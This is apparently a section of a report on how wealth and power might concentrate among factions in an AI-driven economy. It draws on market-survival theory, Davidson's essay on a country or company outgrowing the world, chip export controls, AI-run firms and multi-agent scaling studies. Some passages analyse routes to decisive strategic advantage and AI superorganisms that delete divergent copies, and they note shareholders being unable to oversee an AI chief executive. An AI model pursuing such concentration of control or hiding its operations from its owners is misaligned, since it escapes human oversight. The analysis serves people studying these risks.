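Factions that save equally can still become unequal in wealth if some of them predict the future better. Economists have studied this most thoroughly for *complete markets*, in which traders can buy, for each possible future state of the world, a contract that pays out if that state occurs. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proves that long-run survival in such markets depends only on patience and beliefs, and not on attitudes to risk or other tastes.

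In a companion paper, Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, reduce this to a single number for the case in which each period is an independent draw from the same probabilities. A trader's survival index is

s = ln β − I

where β is the discount factor, meaning the value the trader puts on a unit of benefit next period compared with one now. I is the error of the trader's beliefs, which is zero for somebody who knows the true probabilities. Any trader with a lower index than somebody else eventually vanishes from the market.

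Suppose two factions have logarithmic utility and the same beliefs, but discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97. The ratio of the more patient faction's wealth to the other's grows by a factor of 0.98/0.97, or about 1 per cent, each period. If they start with equal wealth, the more patient faction is a hundred times richer after ln 100 / ln(0.98/0.97), or about 450, periods.

The error term works in the same way. It is the average of ln(true probability / believed probability), weighted by the true probabilities. If a coin is fair and a faction thinks heads has a 60 per cent chance, the error is

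½ ln(0.5/0.6) + ½ ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.020

This is the same 2 per cent loss as in the yard-sale bet. At fair odds, a faction with this belief and logarithmic utility will choose contracts that multiply its capital by 1.2 on heads and 0.8 on tails, which is the yard-sale bet. With a discount factor of 0.98, it would lose in the long run to an accurate rival with a discount factor of 0.97, because its mistake outweighs its greater patience.

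Small errors matter far less. A faction that puts the chance of heads at 51 per cent loses only 0.02 per cent per period, and would need about 23,000 periods to fall a hundredfold behind an equally patient rival. That would take about 23,000 years at one bet a year, but only about 23 days at a thousand independent bets a day.

If all the traders have mistaken beliefs and are equally patient, wealth eventually goes to the one whose beliefs are closest to the truth, and market prices come to reflect that trader's errors. If the traders have logarithmic utility, prices are the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. Each period's outcome moves wealth towards those who thought it more likely, by the same formula statisticians use to update the probabilities of competing theories.

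That formula also implies that a faction with poor forecasts can protect itself by accepting market prices as its beliefs and holding a slice of everything, as an index fund does. It then earns the market's average return, and loses share only if it spends more than the others. Patel suggested in the interview that the Rockefellers' heirs might have been trillionaires by now if they could have held the whole economy this way, which was very hard before index funds existed. A faction that cannot buy into private companies has the same difficulty today.

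### Incomplete markets and similar minds

Blume and Easley found that their result can fail when markets are incomplete. If no contract covers an event, a faction that understands the event better has no direct way to profit from a rival's mistake. A faction that wrongly fears an uninsurable disaster may even save more as a precaution and so grow faster than one that judges the danger correctly. Attitudes to risk then affect which factions survive, which they could not do in complete markets.

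An AI economy would probably lack many of these contracts. Nobody today can easily insure against the discovery of an unknown technology, and factions might be reluctant to trade on plans they wanted to keep secret. Even complete markets are not always enough. *The Market Organism* assumes that total resources stay below a fixed limit, and warns that its conclusions may fail if resources grow too quickly, as they might once robots build robots. Massari finds another exception in economies with very many traders, where attitudes to risk can affect which traders survive, and those with correct beliefs can lose.

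Factions may also stop differing in their forecasts. Trammell and Patel expect everyone with the same budget for investment advice to get the best AI advice it can buy. Some firms may start with valuable private knowledge, but Trammell and Patel think it will become less relevant as the world changes. Factions with the same beliefs have no reason to bet against each other, so neither luck nor skill moves wealth between them. Larger budgets could still buy better advice. One reader of the essay also argued that AI systems, not human owners, would have the advantage in information.

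The factions stay tied only if their forecasts agree, not merely if they are equally accurate. Suppose a coin is fair, and one faction puts the chance of heads at 60 per cent while another puts it at 40. They are equally wrong, but each toss shifts the ratio of their wealth by a factor of 1.5 towards the faction that thought the result more likely. Twelve more heads than tails, or the reverse, would give one of them over 99 per cent of their combined capital. If they start equal, this takes 144 tosses on average, less than a third of the time a more patient faction needed to open a hundredfold gap. Later tosses would reverse the lead, provided the loser was still free to trade. Factions running copies of one model would largely avoid such swings, but factions with different, equally good models might not.

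A shared model would not make factions equally patient, however, because how soon they spend depends on what they want.

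## Whether a larger economy would grow faster and leave the rest behind

Differences in patience or forecasting skill can take centuries to concentrate capital. A lead would widen much sooner if an economy's growth rate rose with its size (p > 1 in von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry's formula). Some researchers expect advanced AI to cause growth of this kind.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by the researcher Tom Davidson, applies the idea to countries. Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by growing, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He calls his conclusions tentative.

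### The superexponential growth argument

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. Davidson expects this to change once AI can do both mental and physical work, because output could buy AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to buy still more of them. The growth rate would then rise as the economy got larger, a pattern called *superexponential* growth. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

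His illustration uses the formula

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is starting output, t is time and k is a constant. This is the same as dY/dt = kY², so the growth rate is kY and p is 2. The table follows two economies that neither trade nor share technology, with k = 0.01 and time in years.

| Year | Output of the larger | Output of the smaller | Ratio | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
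| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 98% |

At the start, the larger economy grows at 2 per cent a year and the smaller at 1 per cent. By year 49, the larger is growing at 100 per cent a year and the smaller at about 2 per cent. The formula gives the larger economy infinite output in year 50, so the formula must fail before then.

The argument works even if growth never comes close to infinite. If two countries follow the same path of accelerating growth, the leader stays the same number of years ahead, but its output becomes a larger multiple of the other's. In Davidson's example, a country produces 50 per cent more than its rival, which is a lead of about 14 years at today's growth rate of 3 per cent. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader produces 128 times as much as its rival. Davidson thinks doubling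 times of a few weeks may be possible in the long run.

### Why twice the computers might do four times the work

Epoch AI, a research group, gives a more specific reason to expect growth to rise with size. Every human worker needs separate training, but a developer can train an AI model once and then run as many copies as its computers allow. With twice the computing power, the developer can run twice as many copies and also train a better model, so that each copy gets more done.

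Let T be the computing power spent on training and I the computing power spent on running the model, known as inference. Epoch AI makes two assumptions. Doubling I doubles output, and developers can trade one kind of computing for the other, so that ten times the training saves a factor of 10^c in inference at the same output. Together these imply that

output is proportional to I × T^c

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If c is 1, doubling either T or I alone doubles output, and doubling both quadruples it. If c were 0.5, doubling both would multiply output by about 2.8.

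The group then imagines an economy in which AI systems make computer chips, the chips never wear out, and all output goes into making more of them. It argues informally that training doubles whenever the stock of chips doubles, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^c. In its equations, however, training builds up gradually and lags behind the chips, so with c = 1 each doubling of the chips eventually raises the growth rate by about 41 per cent rather than 100 per cent. Growth still accelerates, but p is nearer to 1.5 than to 2.

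Epoch AI expects these increasing returns to last for some number of doublings and then end. It says training and inference can usually be traded for each other over only a few orders of magnitude. Increasing returns can continue despite that limit if both grow together, but every product needs some minimum amount of computing, and beyond some point extra training no longer helps.

Its calculation also assumes stable prices, which matters a great deal for a faction that depends on sales for its income. Suppose buyers take four times as much AI work when its price halves. A faction that doubles its computers and quadruples its output then has to halve its price to sell everything, so its revenue only doubles. Measured in revenue, p is back to 1, where size gives no advantage in growth. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling by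 a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Better software and cheaper hardware would lower prices even without extra supply, so this figure doesn't measure how far a single seller's expansion pushes prices down, but it does make stable prices look like a poor assumption. A faction can avoid the fall in price by using its AI itself, for instance to design chips, though it will then run short of whatever AI cannot replace.

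Research has diminishing returns too. A larger economy can afford more researchers, but discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying agreements to restrain AI, assumes in its calibration that effective research capacity grows half as fast as computing power, so four times the computing gives only twice the research. Size matters less when the feedback is weaker. With p = 1.1, an economy twice as large as its rival grows only 7 per cent faster, such as 2.14 per cent a year instead of 2. Differences in saving or luck could easily outweigh a gap that small.

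### Trade makes the bloc the unit that grows

The two economies in the table were cut off from each other. Countries that trade can use one another's components and inventions, so Davidson argues that the relevant size is that of the trading bloc. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. If it stopped trading while the countries that produce the other 75 per cent kept trading with one another, they would outgrow it.

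The same calculation applies to the four factions with 40, 25, 20 and 15 units of capital. Suppose A, the largest, refuses to trade and the others keep trading among themselves. With k = 0.0005, the bloc of 60 units grows at first by 3 per cent a year and A by 2 per cent. After 33 years the bloc has 6,000 units and A has about 118. A has nearly tripled its capital, but its share has fallen from 40 per cent to 2 per cent. If all four had traded and divided the gains in proportion to their size, their shares would have stayed constant.

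A leader therefore needs more than half of all output to win without trade. Once it has that much, it may not need to stop trading, because it can insist on terms that preserve its lead. A could also pass half by joining with even the smallest of the others, D, since together they hold 55 units. Similarly, in one of Davidson's examples, 51 people with equal incomes could shut out another 49.

Davidson thinks a single country could plausibly come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose from 1 per cent to 8 per cent between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would go from 25 per cent to more than 70 per cent. The same increase would take China from 20 per cent to two thirds. Britain's rise is weak support for this, since it took 400 years and ended with the rest of the world still producing more than eleven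 times as much. A bloc would not need to grow as much, because on Davidson's figures the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce slightly more than half of world output.

### Leaders that depend on their suppliers

No country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on many other suppliers, and a country that cut itself off would have to rediscover what those companies know.

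Davidson replies that a leader might still accept this loss of output. Suppose that ending trade cut everyone's output to a third. A leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half, and would regain its old output after about 1.6 doublings. That takes 19 months if output doubles every year and 11 days if it doubles every week. The leader could also threaten to end trade to get a better deal, or withdraw gradually so that its output never fell.

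The reply depends on everyone losing equally. If a leader with 60 per cent of output falls to a third of its former level, and the others, who still trade with one another, fall only to two thirds, the leader then has about 43 per cent and loses the race. Davidson raised a related problem in a discussion below the essay. A company like ASML could ask the leader for a large part of the profits and, if refused, wait six months and work with the runner-up. A commenter answered that an AI far beyond human ability could buy the company, hire its staff or outbid it for its suppliers. Davidson thought replacing ASML would still take many months, because the company had built its factories from many years' worth of its suppliers' output.

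### How followers catch up

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is *technological diffusion*, the spread of a leader's methods to followers by copying, trade, leaks or theft. Followers can copy discoveries that the leader had to make itself. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades in the twentieth century, largely by adopting existing technology.

AI seems especially easy to copy. Davidson thinks OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it and publishing a graph of its performance. Anyone who can buy access to a model can use its answers to train another one, a technique called *distillation*. He also considers it unrealistic to stop every rival from obtaining a robot or phone and taking it apart.

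*Agreements Have a Clock* puts diffusion into an equation. In each month, the follower makes some progress through its own research and also closes a fraction δ of its gap behind the leader. If the leader gains a points of capability a month and the follower's own research adds b, the gap settles at

(a − b) / δ

With a = 10, b = 4 and δ = 0.1, the follower ends up 60 points behind, which is six months of the leader's progress. If δ falls to 0.02, the gap grows to 300 points, or two and a half years. With no diffusion (δ = 0), the gap would grow without limit.

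Cutting trade is one way to lower δ. In the diffusion equation of *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), a country catches up with the world's best technology at a speed proportional to a factor that can represent its openness to trade, its foreign investment or its ability to absorb new methods. The leader's income from trade is hard to separate from its customers' learning here, because they learn from the same sales that earn it money.

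Davidson expects those sales to be very large. Suppose American companies have the best AI. Their AI would be most useful when combined with factories, raw materials and manual workers, and most of these are in other countries. American AI systems would therefore direct workers in, say, German factories to build better machines and eventually robots. The robots would start out in Germany and build the next generation there.

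The location of the robots doesn't determine who profits from them. Davidson thinks German factory owners might keep most of the gain if several AI companies compete for German customers, whereas a single seller could charge monopoly prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models AI as an imported input of this kind. Companies that adopt it cut their costs but send fees abroad. In an economy of factions, the fees add to the seller's capital wherever the machines are, and the seller could use them to buy the factories too.

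### What it would take to stop the copying

Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. That effort would cost money. If the two economies in the table traded freely and grew as one, they would have 5 and 2.5 units after 20 years. Without trade, they would have 3.3 and 1.25. By refusing to trade, the larger economy would give up a third of its output to raise its share of their combined output from 67 to 73 per cent. It might accept that loss if it cared more about being ahead than about being rich.

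Individual companies have even less reason to hold back from selling abroad. An American company that sells to a foreign one gets paid for the product but not for what the buyer's country learns from it. The government would have to ban many profitable sales or make foreigners pay extra for what their countries learn. Davidson doubts that the United States is coordinated enough for this, and he thinks that shutting out other democracies would offend many Americans. But he thinks a small group that had seized power might impose such restrictions, or a group of allied countries might try to outgrow authoritarian ones by extending today's export controls.

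One commenter on the essay thought a leader would have a much easier time. It would keep its best AI for itself and sell only the second-best, which would still beat anything its rivals could make. Those rivals also couldn't copy its machines quickly, because people would be trying to reverse-engineer what a superintelligent AI had designed. If technology advanced a hundred times faster than it does today, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of progress at today's rate.

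Davidson answered that AI would speed up copying as well as invention. The commenter pointed out that this works only if the copiers have AI of similar quality. In the gap equation, if research on both sides became ten times faster and δ did not change, the follower would still be six months behind, but those six months would contain ten times as much progress. Davidson then agreed that a country six months behind might be too slow during a burst of AI progress. He added that the burst must end, and that followers would soon afterward have AI about as good as the leader's. They might still catch up then if industry had years of growth ahead.

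The commenter's argument also holds only if the leader has no close competitor. Two factions with equally good AI would each be tempted to sell their best system before the other did.

### The American chip rule of November 2026

The United States is already trying to slow diffusion to China. Since October 2022 it has gradually restricted exports of advanced chips, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in data centres elsewhere. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting around the limits this way, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

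Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

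Early evidence suggests that such measures can slow a follower down. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another Chinese company, Z.AI, has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing distillation.

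In the gap equation, safeguards against distillation lower δ, and a shortage of chips lowers b. If both halved in the earlier example, the gap would grow from 60 points to 160. The equation leaves out the possibility that restrictions push followers to invent more. In the same week, Z.AI released a smaller model with a new design and said it matched models about three to four times its size.

Blocking diffusion also has costs for the leader's trading partners. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that the rule may endanger projects that rely on Chinese demand.

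American policy has not been consistent, much as Davidson would expect. In January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened controls by replacing a presumption of refusal for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China with a case-by-case review. The November rule repeals most of an earlier regulation, including a control on exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The Treasury Secretary complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that President Trump suggested the delay may have been meant to protect relations with Beijing.

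### Could one company outgrow everyone else?

A company is closer than a country to what this report calls a faction, and it can keep secrets more easily. A single management can refuse any sale that would help its rivals, so Davidson thinks diffusion would be less of a problem for a company. He considers it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that one company could outgrow the rest of the world.

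The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating AI research first and then buying most of the world's computing power. It would then have to turn that monopoly into physical capital before a rival caught up. Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, or four times annual output. Nobody could buy more than half of that directly, even with $1 trillion a year to spend, so the company would have to build machines that build more machines.

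He supposes, generously, that it acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months left. If its capital doubles every month, it ends up with

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

which is more than the $400 trillion that everyone else holds. The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. Davidson estimated that physical capital would double about once a year just after the arrival of AI that can do all human work. At that rate the company would have less than $1.7 trillion after nine months, and would need almost nine years to pass $400 trillion even if nobody else grew at all. He therefore bet against it.

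He later added a note to the essay saying that he had started counting too early. The company needs its fast-growing machines only at the end of a *software intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software. Until then, its rivals have much worse AI. By the end, the company would have had more time to experiment with robots and far better AI to design them, so a short doubling time is more likely. A commenter added that the doubling time might also shorten along the way. If the growth rate doubled with every three doublings of capital, an initial doubling time of 2.4 months would be enough.

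In the discussion, Davidson described the version he then thought might be most plausible, in which the company has a lead of about six months, $250 billion of physical capital and a doubling time that starts at about a month and gets shorter. If the doubling time stayed at a month, $250 billion would take almost 11 months to pass $400 trillion, which is longer than the company's lead. He still thought the company would probably fail. Once the others had equally good AI, their larger stock of physical capital would give them the advantage, and they would learn more from building the next generation of machines.

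A faction that overtook all the others might not stay ahead. When technology reaches its physical limits, the leader stops improving and followers can catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could still keep its lead by claiming resources that nobody owns yet, above all in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A faction with 90 per cent of output might take 90 per cent of the solar system and keep that share after the others had caught up in technology. If the first to arrive could claim everything, that faction might take an even larger share, which would concentrate capital further.

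### Factions that own parts of each other

Unlike countries, which are mostly separate economies, factions may invest in the same economy. If the fastest-growing company sells shares, its rivals can buy them and grow with it. Suppose A's company is worth 40 units and C swaps 10 units for a quarter of it. If the company then grows tenfold to 400, C's stake also grows tenfold, to 100.

If everyone saw the growth coming, C could hardly expect such a low price. A's owners would ask buyers to pay for the expected growth in advance, which would give the owners a large one-time gain. After that, A and the buyers of its stock would earn the same return, and A's share of all capital would stop rising even while its company outgrew every other. To keep its share rising, A would have to refuse outside investors, as many fast-growing private companies already refuse ordinary savers, and fund its expansion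 from its own profits.

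## How large an AI-run firm could grow

A faction that pays for its own expansion still has to manage everything it buys and builds. This gets harder for human companies as they grow, which is one reason no company has come close to owning the whole economy. The argument for a single conglomerate assumes that AI companies would not have this problem.

### Why firms stop growing

In 1933 the economist Frank Knight pointed out that the hope of monopoly profits gives every firm a reason to expand without limit. The standard explanation for why one big firm does not produce everything is that the difficulty of coordinating work limits a firm's size. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) traces this explanation to Austin Robinson in 1934 and Ronald Coase in 1937.

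Coase also explained why firms exist. A buyer on the market has to find out prices, negotiate, write a contract and check that the seller keeps to it, whereas a manager can just give an employee an instruction. But managers get overloaded, messages get garbled, and employees pursue their own interests. A firm expands until doing one more task itself would cost as much as buying it from somebody else.

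A simple model shows how these costs could set a limit. Suppose a company with n offices pays a fixed cost F once, for instance to design a product, and spends c on coordinating each pair of offices. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the cost per office is

F/n + c(n − 1)/2

which is lowest when n = √(2F/c). With F = 5,000 and c = 1, the best size is 100 offices. If AI made coordination a hundred times cheaper, the best size would be 1,000 offices, which is only ten times as many. There would be no best size at all if c fell to zero. Whether AI removes coordination costs or merely shrinks them therefore matters a great deal.

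### A company of copies

Wei Dai's 2019 essay *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* argues that AI would remove nearly all of the coordination costs that limit a firm's size. Dai observes that these costs rise faster than the number of people involved, and he attributes many of them to differences in what people want. Employees shirk or play politics, so firms pay for monitoring and audits, and colleagues hide information from one another or spend effort on looking good. If every worker were an AI trying to do what the chief executive wanted, these costs would mostly disappear. Looking only at efficiency, he saw no reason why copies of one AI should not run everything.

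He also lists advantages of size, including fixed costs, networks that become more useful as more people join, and the gains from merging two monopolies. The last is the least obvious. Suppose one mine has all the copper ore, only one smelter can refine it, neither has running costs, and buyers take 100 − p tonnes at a price of p per tonne. As separate companies, the mine charges 50 per tonne and the smelter adds 25, so they sell 25 tonnes at 75 and earn 1,875 between them. A single owner would charge 50, sell 50 tonnes and earn 2,500, which is a third more, and buyers would pay less per tonne.

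In von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry's formula, removing the disadvantages of size only raises the exponent p to 1, at which equally efficient factions keep their shares. For the largest faction to pull ahead, size must also bring advantages, and must keep bringing them at sizes no company has yet reached.

Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) had already worked out how the superorganisms in Bostrom's account might stay united. Its superorganisms are groups of emulations (software models of particular human brains) that will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group could save an emulation at its most alert, copy it for each short job and delete the copy afterwards. It could also teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best pupil as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. Self-interested emulations would try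 to escape this treatment.

Deletion is also Shulman's answer to changing loyalties. Copies begin with the same motives, which their makers can test thoroughly, but different experiences might make those motives diverge. Members of a superorganism would therefore agree to be replaced after a limited time by a new copy of the saved original. But whatever a deleted copy has learned is lost unless the group saves a new template that includes it. A company whose work takes years to learn would have to accept either some loss of knowledge or some change in its copies' motives.

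He expected superorganisms to dominate any unregulated market, because even a modest productivity advantage would let them outbid other emulations for computers. He was predicting what kind of organisation would win, which leaves open how many superorganisms there would be, since two rival groups could both use these methods.

Patel gives the most detailed picture of such a company in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. His example is Google run by an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Copies of the AI replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every code change and handle every negotiation. A central "mega-Sundar" sends out specialised copies and reabsorbs what they learn. Google might spend $100 billion a year on computing for the mega-Sundar alone, because a single strategic decision can be worth billions.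 The company could also copy whole teams that had worked well together, which human firms cannot do. Patel gives a 25 per cent chance that such firms will work roughly this way.

His firm has no conflict between managers and workers, but it has a worse one with its shareholders. The AI chief executive would know everything that happens in the company, while outside shareholders would know as little as they do now. In the earlier example of four factions that pool their assets under A's management, B, C and D could still vote A out, but they might be unable to tell whether they should.

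### What headquarters can know

Size causes other problems besides conflict. Even perfectly loyal managers have to get information to whoever makes the decisions, and in 1945 Friedrich Hayek argued that this was impossible for a whole economy. Much useful knowledge is local, short-lived or hard to put into words, such as which lorries are about to make a journey half empty. He concluded that the people on the spot should decide.

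In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask how AI changes this argument. They compare, for example, a chain of cafés owned by headquarters with one in which each manager owns her own café. Everyone first decides how much effort to invest, for instance in learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can specify this effort in advance, so the parties bargain over the proceeds afterwards. A manager who owns her café can threaten to leave and run it alone, which strengthens her bargaining position and so gives her more reason to invest.

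If her knowledge cannot leave her head, the model agrees with Hayek. Headquarters can do nothing with the ovens unless she cooperates, so taking them away from her weakens her incentives and gains nothing. But if AI can record what she knows and pass it on, headquarters can use it to run the cafés together, and central ownership may produce more. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig prove that it does whenever

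λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

The symbol λ measures the gain from coordination. If an extra hour of a manager's effort is worth $100 when headquarters works with her café alone, and $150 when it runs her café jointly with others, λ is 150/100, or 1.5. If the same hour is worth only $20 when she works without headquarters, α is 20/100, or 0.2. N is the number of cafés, and K is the number that headquarters can process.

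The factor N/K appears because only K of the N cafés benefit from λ under central ownership. The bracket measures the managers' incentives when they own the cafés. The 1 in it is what a manager gets from dealing with headquarters one to one, and the rest is the value of being able to leave. The model's bargaining rule gives working alone a weight of 1/2 and dealing with headquarters a weight of (N − 1)/(2(N + 1)), so the ratio of the first to the second is (N + 1)/(N − 1).

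With ten cafés and α = 0.2, the bracket is about 1.24. To pass the test, λ has to exceed 2.49 if headquarters can process only five cafés, but only 1.24 if it can process all ten. A chain with λ = 1.5 fails if headquarters can process eight cafés and passes if it can process nine. Failing the test does not prove that separate ownership is better, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

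In the economic model, AI makes more knowledge transferable and raises K. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that by 2025 an AI model could already take in hundreds of pages at once, or even a couple of thousand, and look up further facts as needed. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

The model gives much less support to the idea of one firm. It holds λ constant however many cafés headquarters coordinates, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge is a strong assumption. With full processing capacity and α = 0.2, the threshold is 1.204 for a chain of 100 cafés and 1.200 for a chain of 1,000, so ten chains of 100 would do practically as well as one chain of 1,000. The model would favour the single chain only if λ kept rising with size, as it might if every café bought from the same few suppliers.

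The model also assumes that managers have interests of their own. If they were copies of the AI at headquarters and shared its goals, they would invest the right amount no matter who owned the ovens. As Wei Dai expected, this would remove the incentive problem that gives separate ownership its advantage, leaving only the limits on knowledge and processing.

### Cookies, Walmart and the speed of light

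Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's most detailed evidence comes from shops. In the 1980s, headquarters at the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, which biscuits to bake and when to hand out free samples. The chain's co-founder, Debbi Fields, said a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". From 1987, Walmart linked all its stores to headquarters by satellite. Its central managers then chose what each store would stock and how much of it.

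Large chains took over much of American retailing in these years. Single-store businesses' share of sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007. The four largest retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to more than 40 per cent today. This fits the theory, but chains also grew for other reasons, such as their power to bargain with manufacturers. Better information seems to have made big retailers bigger, but after almost four decades of running stores by satellite and computer, Walmart still has large competitors.

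But *The Headless Firm* (2026), a paper on how AI changes the boundaries of companies, cites earlier work by Brynjolfsson himself, with Lorin Hitt, which found that information technology led to decentralisation. It adds that a firm's best structure also depends on how quickly knowledge goes out of date.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several reasons decisions might stay local even in an economy run by AI. Rare situations leave little data for a central system to learn from. Signals also take time to travel. A message takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to act on its own. Local decisions may also work better in turbulent periods, and laws may block mergers or require a human to decide.

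Most of these are reasons to delegate decisions to somebody on the spot, which doesn't require giving them ownership. A Mars rover, for example, steers itself but still belongs to NASA. A faction made of copies with the same goal could likewise delegate nearly every decision and remain one faction. Law is the exception, because a competition authority can stop a company from growing however well it is organised.

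### Cheaper markets

So far AI has reduced only the costs inside the firm, but Coase's theory also counts the costs of buying from others, and AI should reduce those too. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, argues that AI agents may learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check compliance at very low cost. An agent can ask hundreds of suppliers for quotes at once, and its time is cheap enough that it can begin negotiating months in advance.

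How much a firm does itself then depends on whether AI cuts its internal costs or its market costs further. Suppose a company would spend 8 on coordinating a task internally and 10 on arranging to buy it. If AI halves both costs, the company still does the task itself, because 4 is less than 5. If AI cuts the internal cost to 4 but the market cost to 2, the company buys the task instead and gets smaller, even though its internal cost has halved.

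Contracts that are easier to make could also replace some of the advantages Wei Dai attributes to size. The mine and the smelter could together earn the full 2,500 without a common owner if the mine supplied ore at cost in return for a fixed fee. Any fee between 1,250 and 1,875 would leave both better off than before. Companies often fail to reach such agreements because each side hides what it knows about costs and demand, a problem AI agents might reduce.

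AI agents may even be able to trust each other in ways people can't. Hadfield and Koh describe research on agents that can read one another's source code. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. If each can submit a program that inspects the other's program before acting, cooperation can be stable even when they play only once. Two factions with different goals could then get some of the benefits of unity while staying independent.

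However, AI could also make some market problems worse. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. When AI makes them almost effortless to write, employers receive too many and have more trouble finding the right person. Sellers may respond to AI shopping agents by making their prices harder to compare. Hadfield and Koh add that AI agents still lack the registration and legal identity that let people and companies sue each other over a broken contract.

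Hadfield and Koh also give reasons to expect larger firms. An AI company's operations produce data that improve its agents, and it can copy each improvement to all of them at once. Skills learned in one industry may also carry over to another. They describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can combine or split up their capabilities. As AI makes it cheaper to keep different capabilities within one firm, and the same capabilities become valuable across different markets, the economy in the model changes suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate in many industries.

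A firm's internal costs may have further to fall than the costs of trading with others, because AI copies with the same goal have no reason to hide anything from each other. A buyer and a seller want different prices, and cheaper negotiation makes that conflict less expensive but does not end it. The large firm's advantage then depends on whether its copies actually share a goal and work well together, and researchers can begin to test both.

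### Whether more agents get more done

Early results for teams of AI agents were discouraging. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues identified 14 ways such teams go wrong. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite the paper as evidence that one strong agent often does better than a team, and count this in favour of centralisation. But it is hard to use this evidence to support a company of a million AI copies, because such a company is itself a team.

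*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, giving each the same tools and the same total computing. The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent. On planning tasks, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. Teams also tended to do worse when a single agent got more than about 45 per cent of a task right.

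Part of the reason is that agents lose details when they have to compress what they know into messages. Mistakes also spread. By the study's measure, teams of agents that worked separately amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams with a central coordinator that checked the work amplified them 4.4 times. That supports having a headquarters. But the experiment tested whether to divide a fixed amount of computing among several agents, and a growing company would buy more computing as it added copies.

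*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents building web applications and found a best size, as the office model predicts. The amount of text each agent had to process was lowest at about eight agents and rose beyond that. Eight is far below a million, but the figure applies only to one way of organising one kind of work.

Other teams have gained from size. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave agents unfamiliar puzzles and a shared folder, but no assigned roles. A team solved up to four times as many puzzles as the same number of agents working alone, and this advantage grew with team size. A firm with increasing returns would show the same pattern. The advantage could disappear when computing was scarce or when the agents had no clear way to measure their progress.

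In an Anthropic experiment of August 2026, 45 agents sharing a forum found 266 security flaws in 15 open-source projects, while agents working independently found 21, according to *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese summary of the study. The comparison overstates the team's advantage because the team produced about four times as much output and searched more of the code. On the parts that both groups searched, the cost per flaw was about the same, which is closer to constant returns than to increasing ones. However, only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the team found flaws that the independent agents missed.

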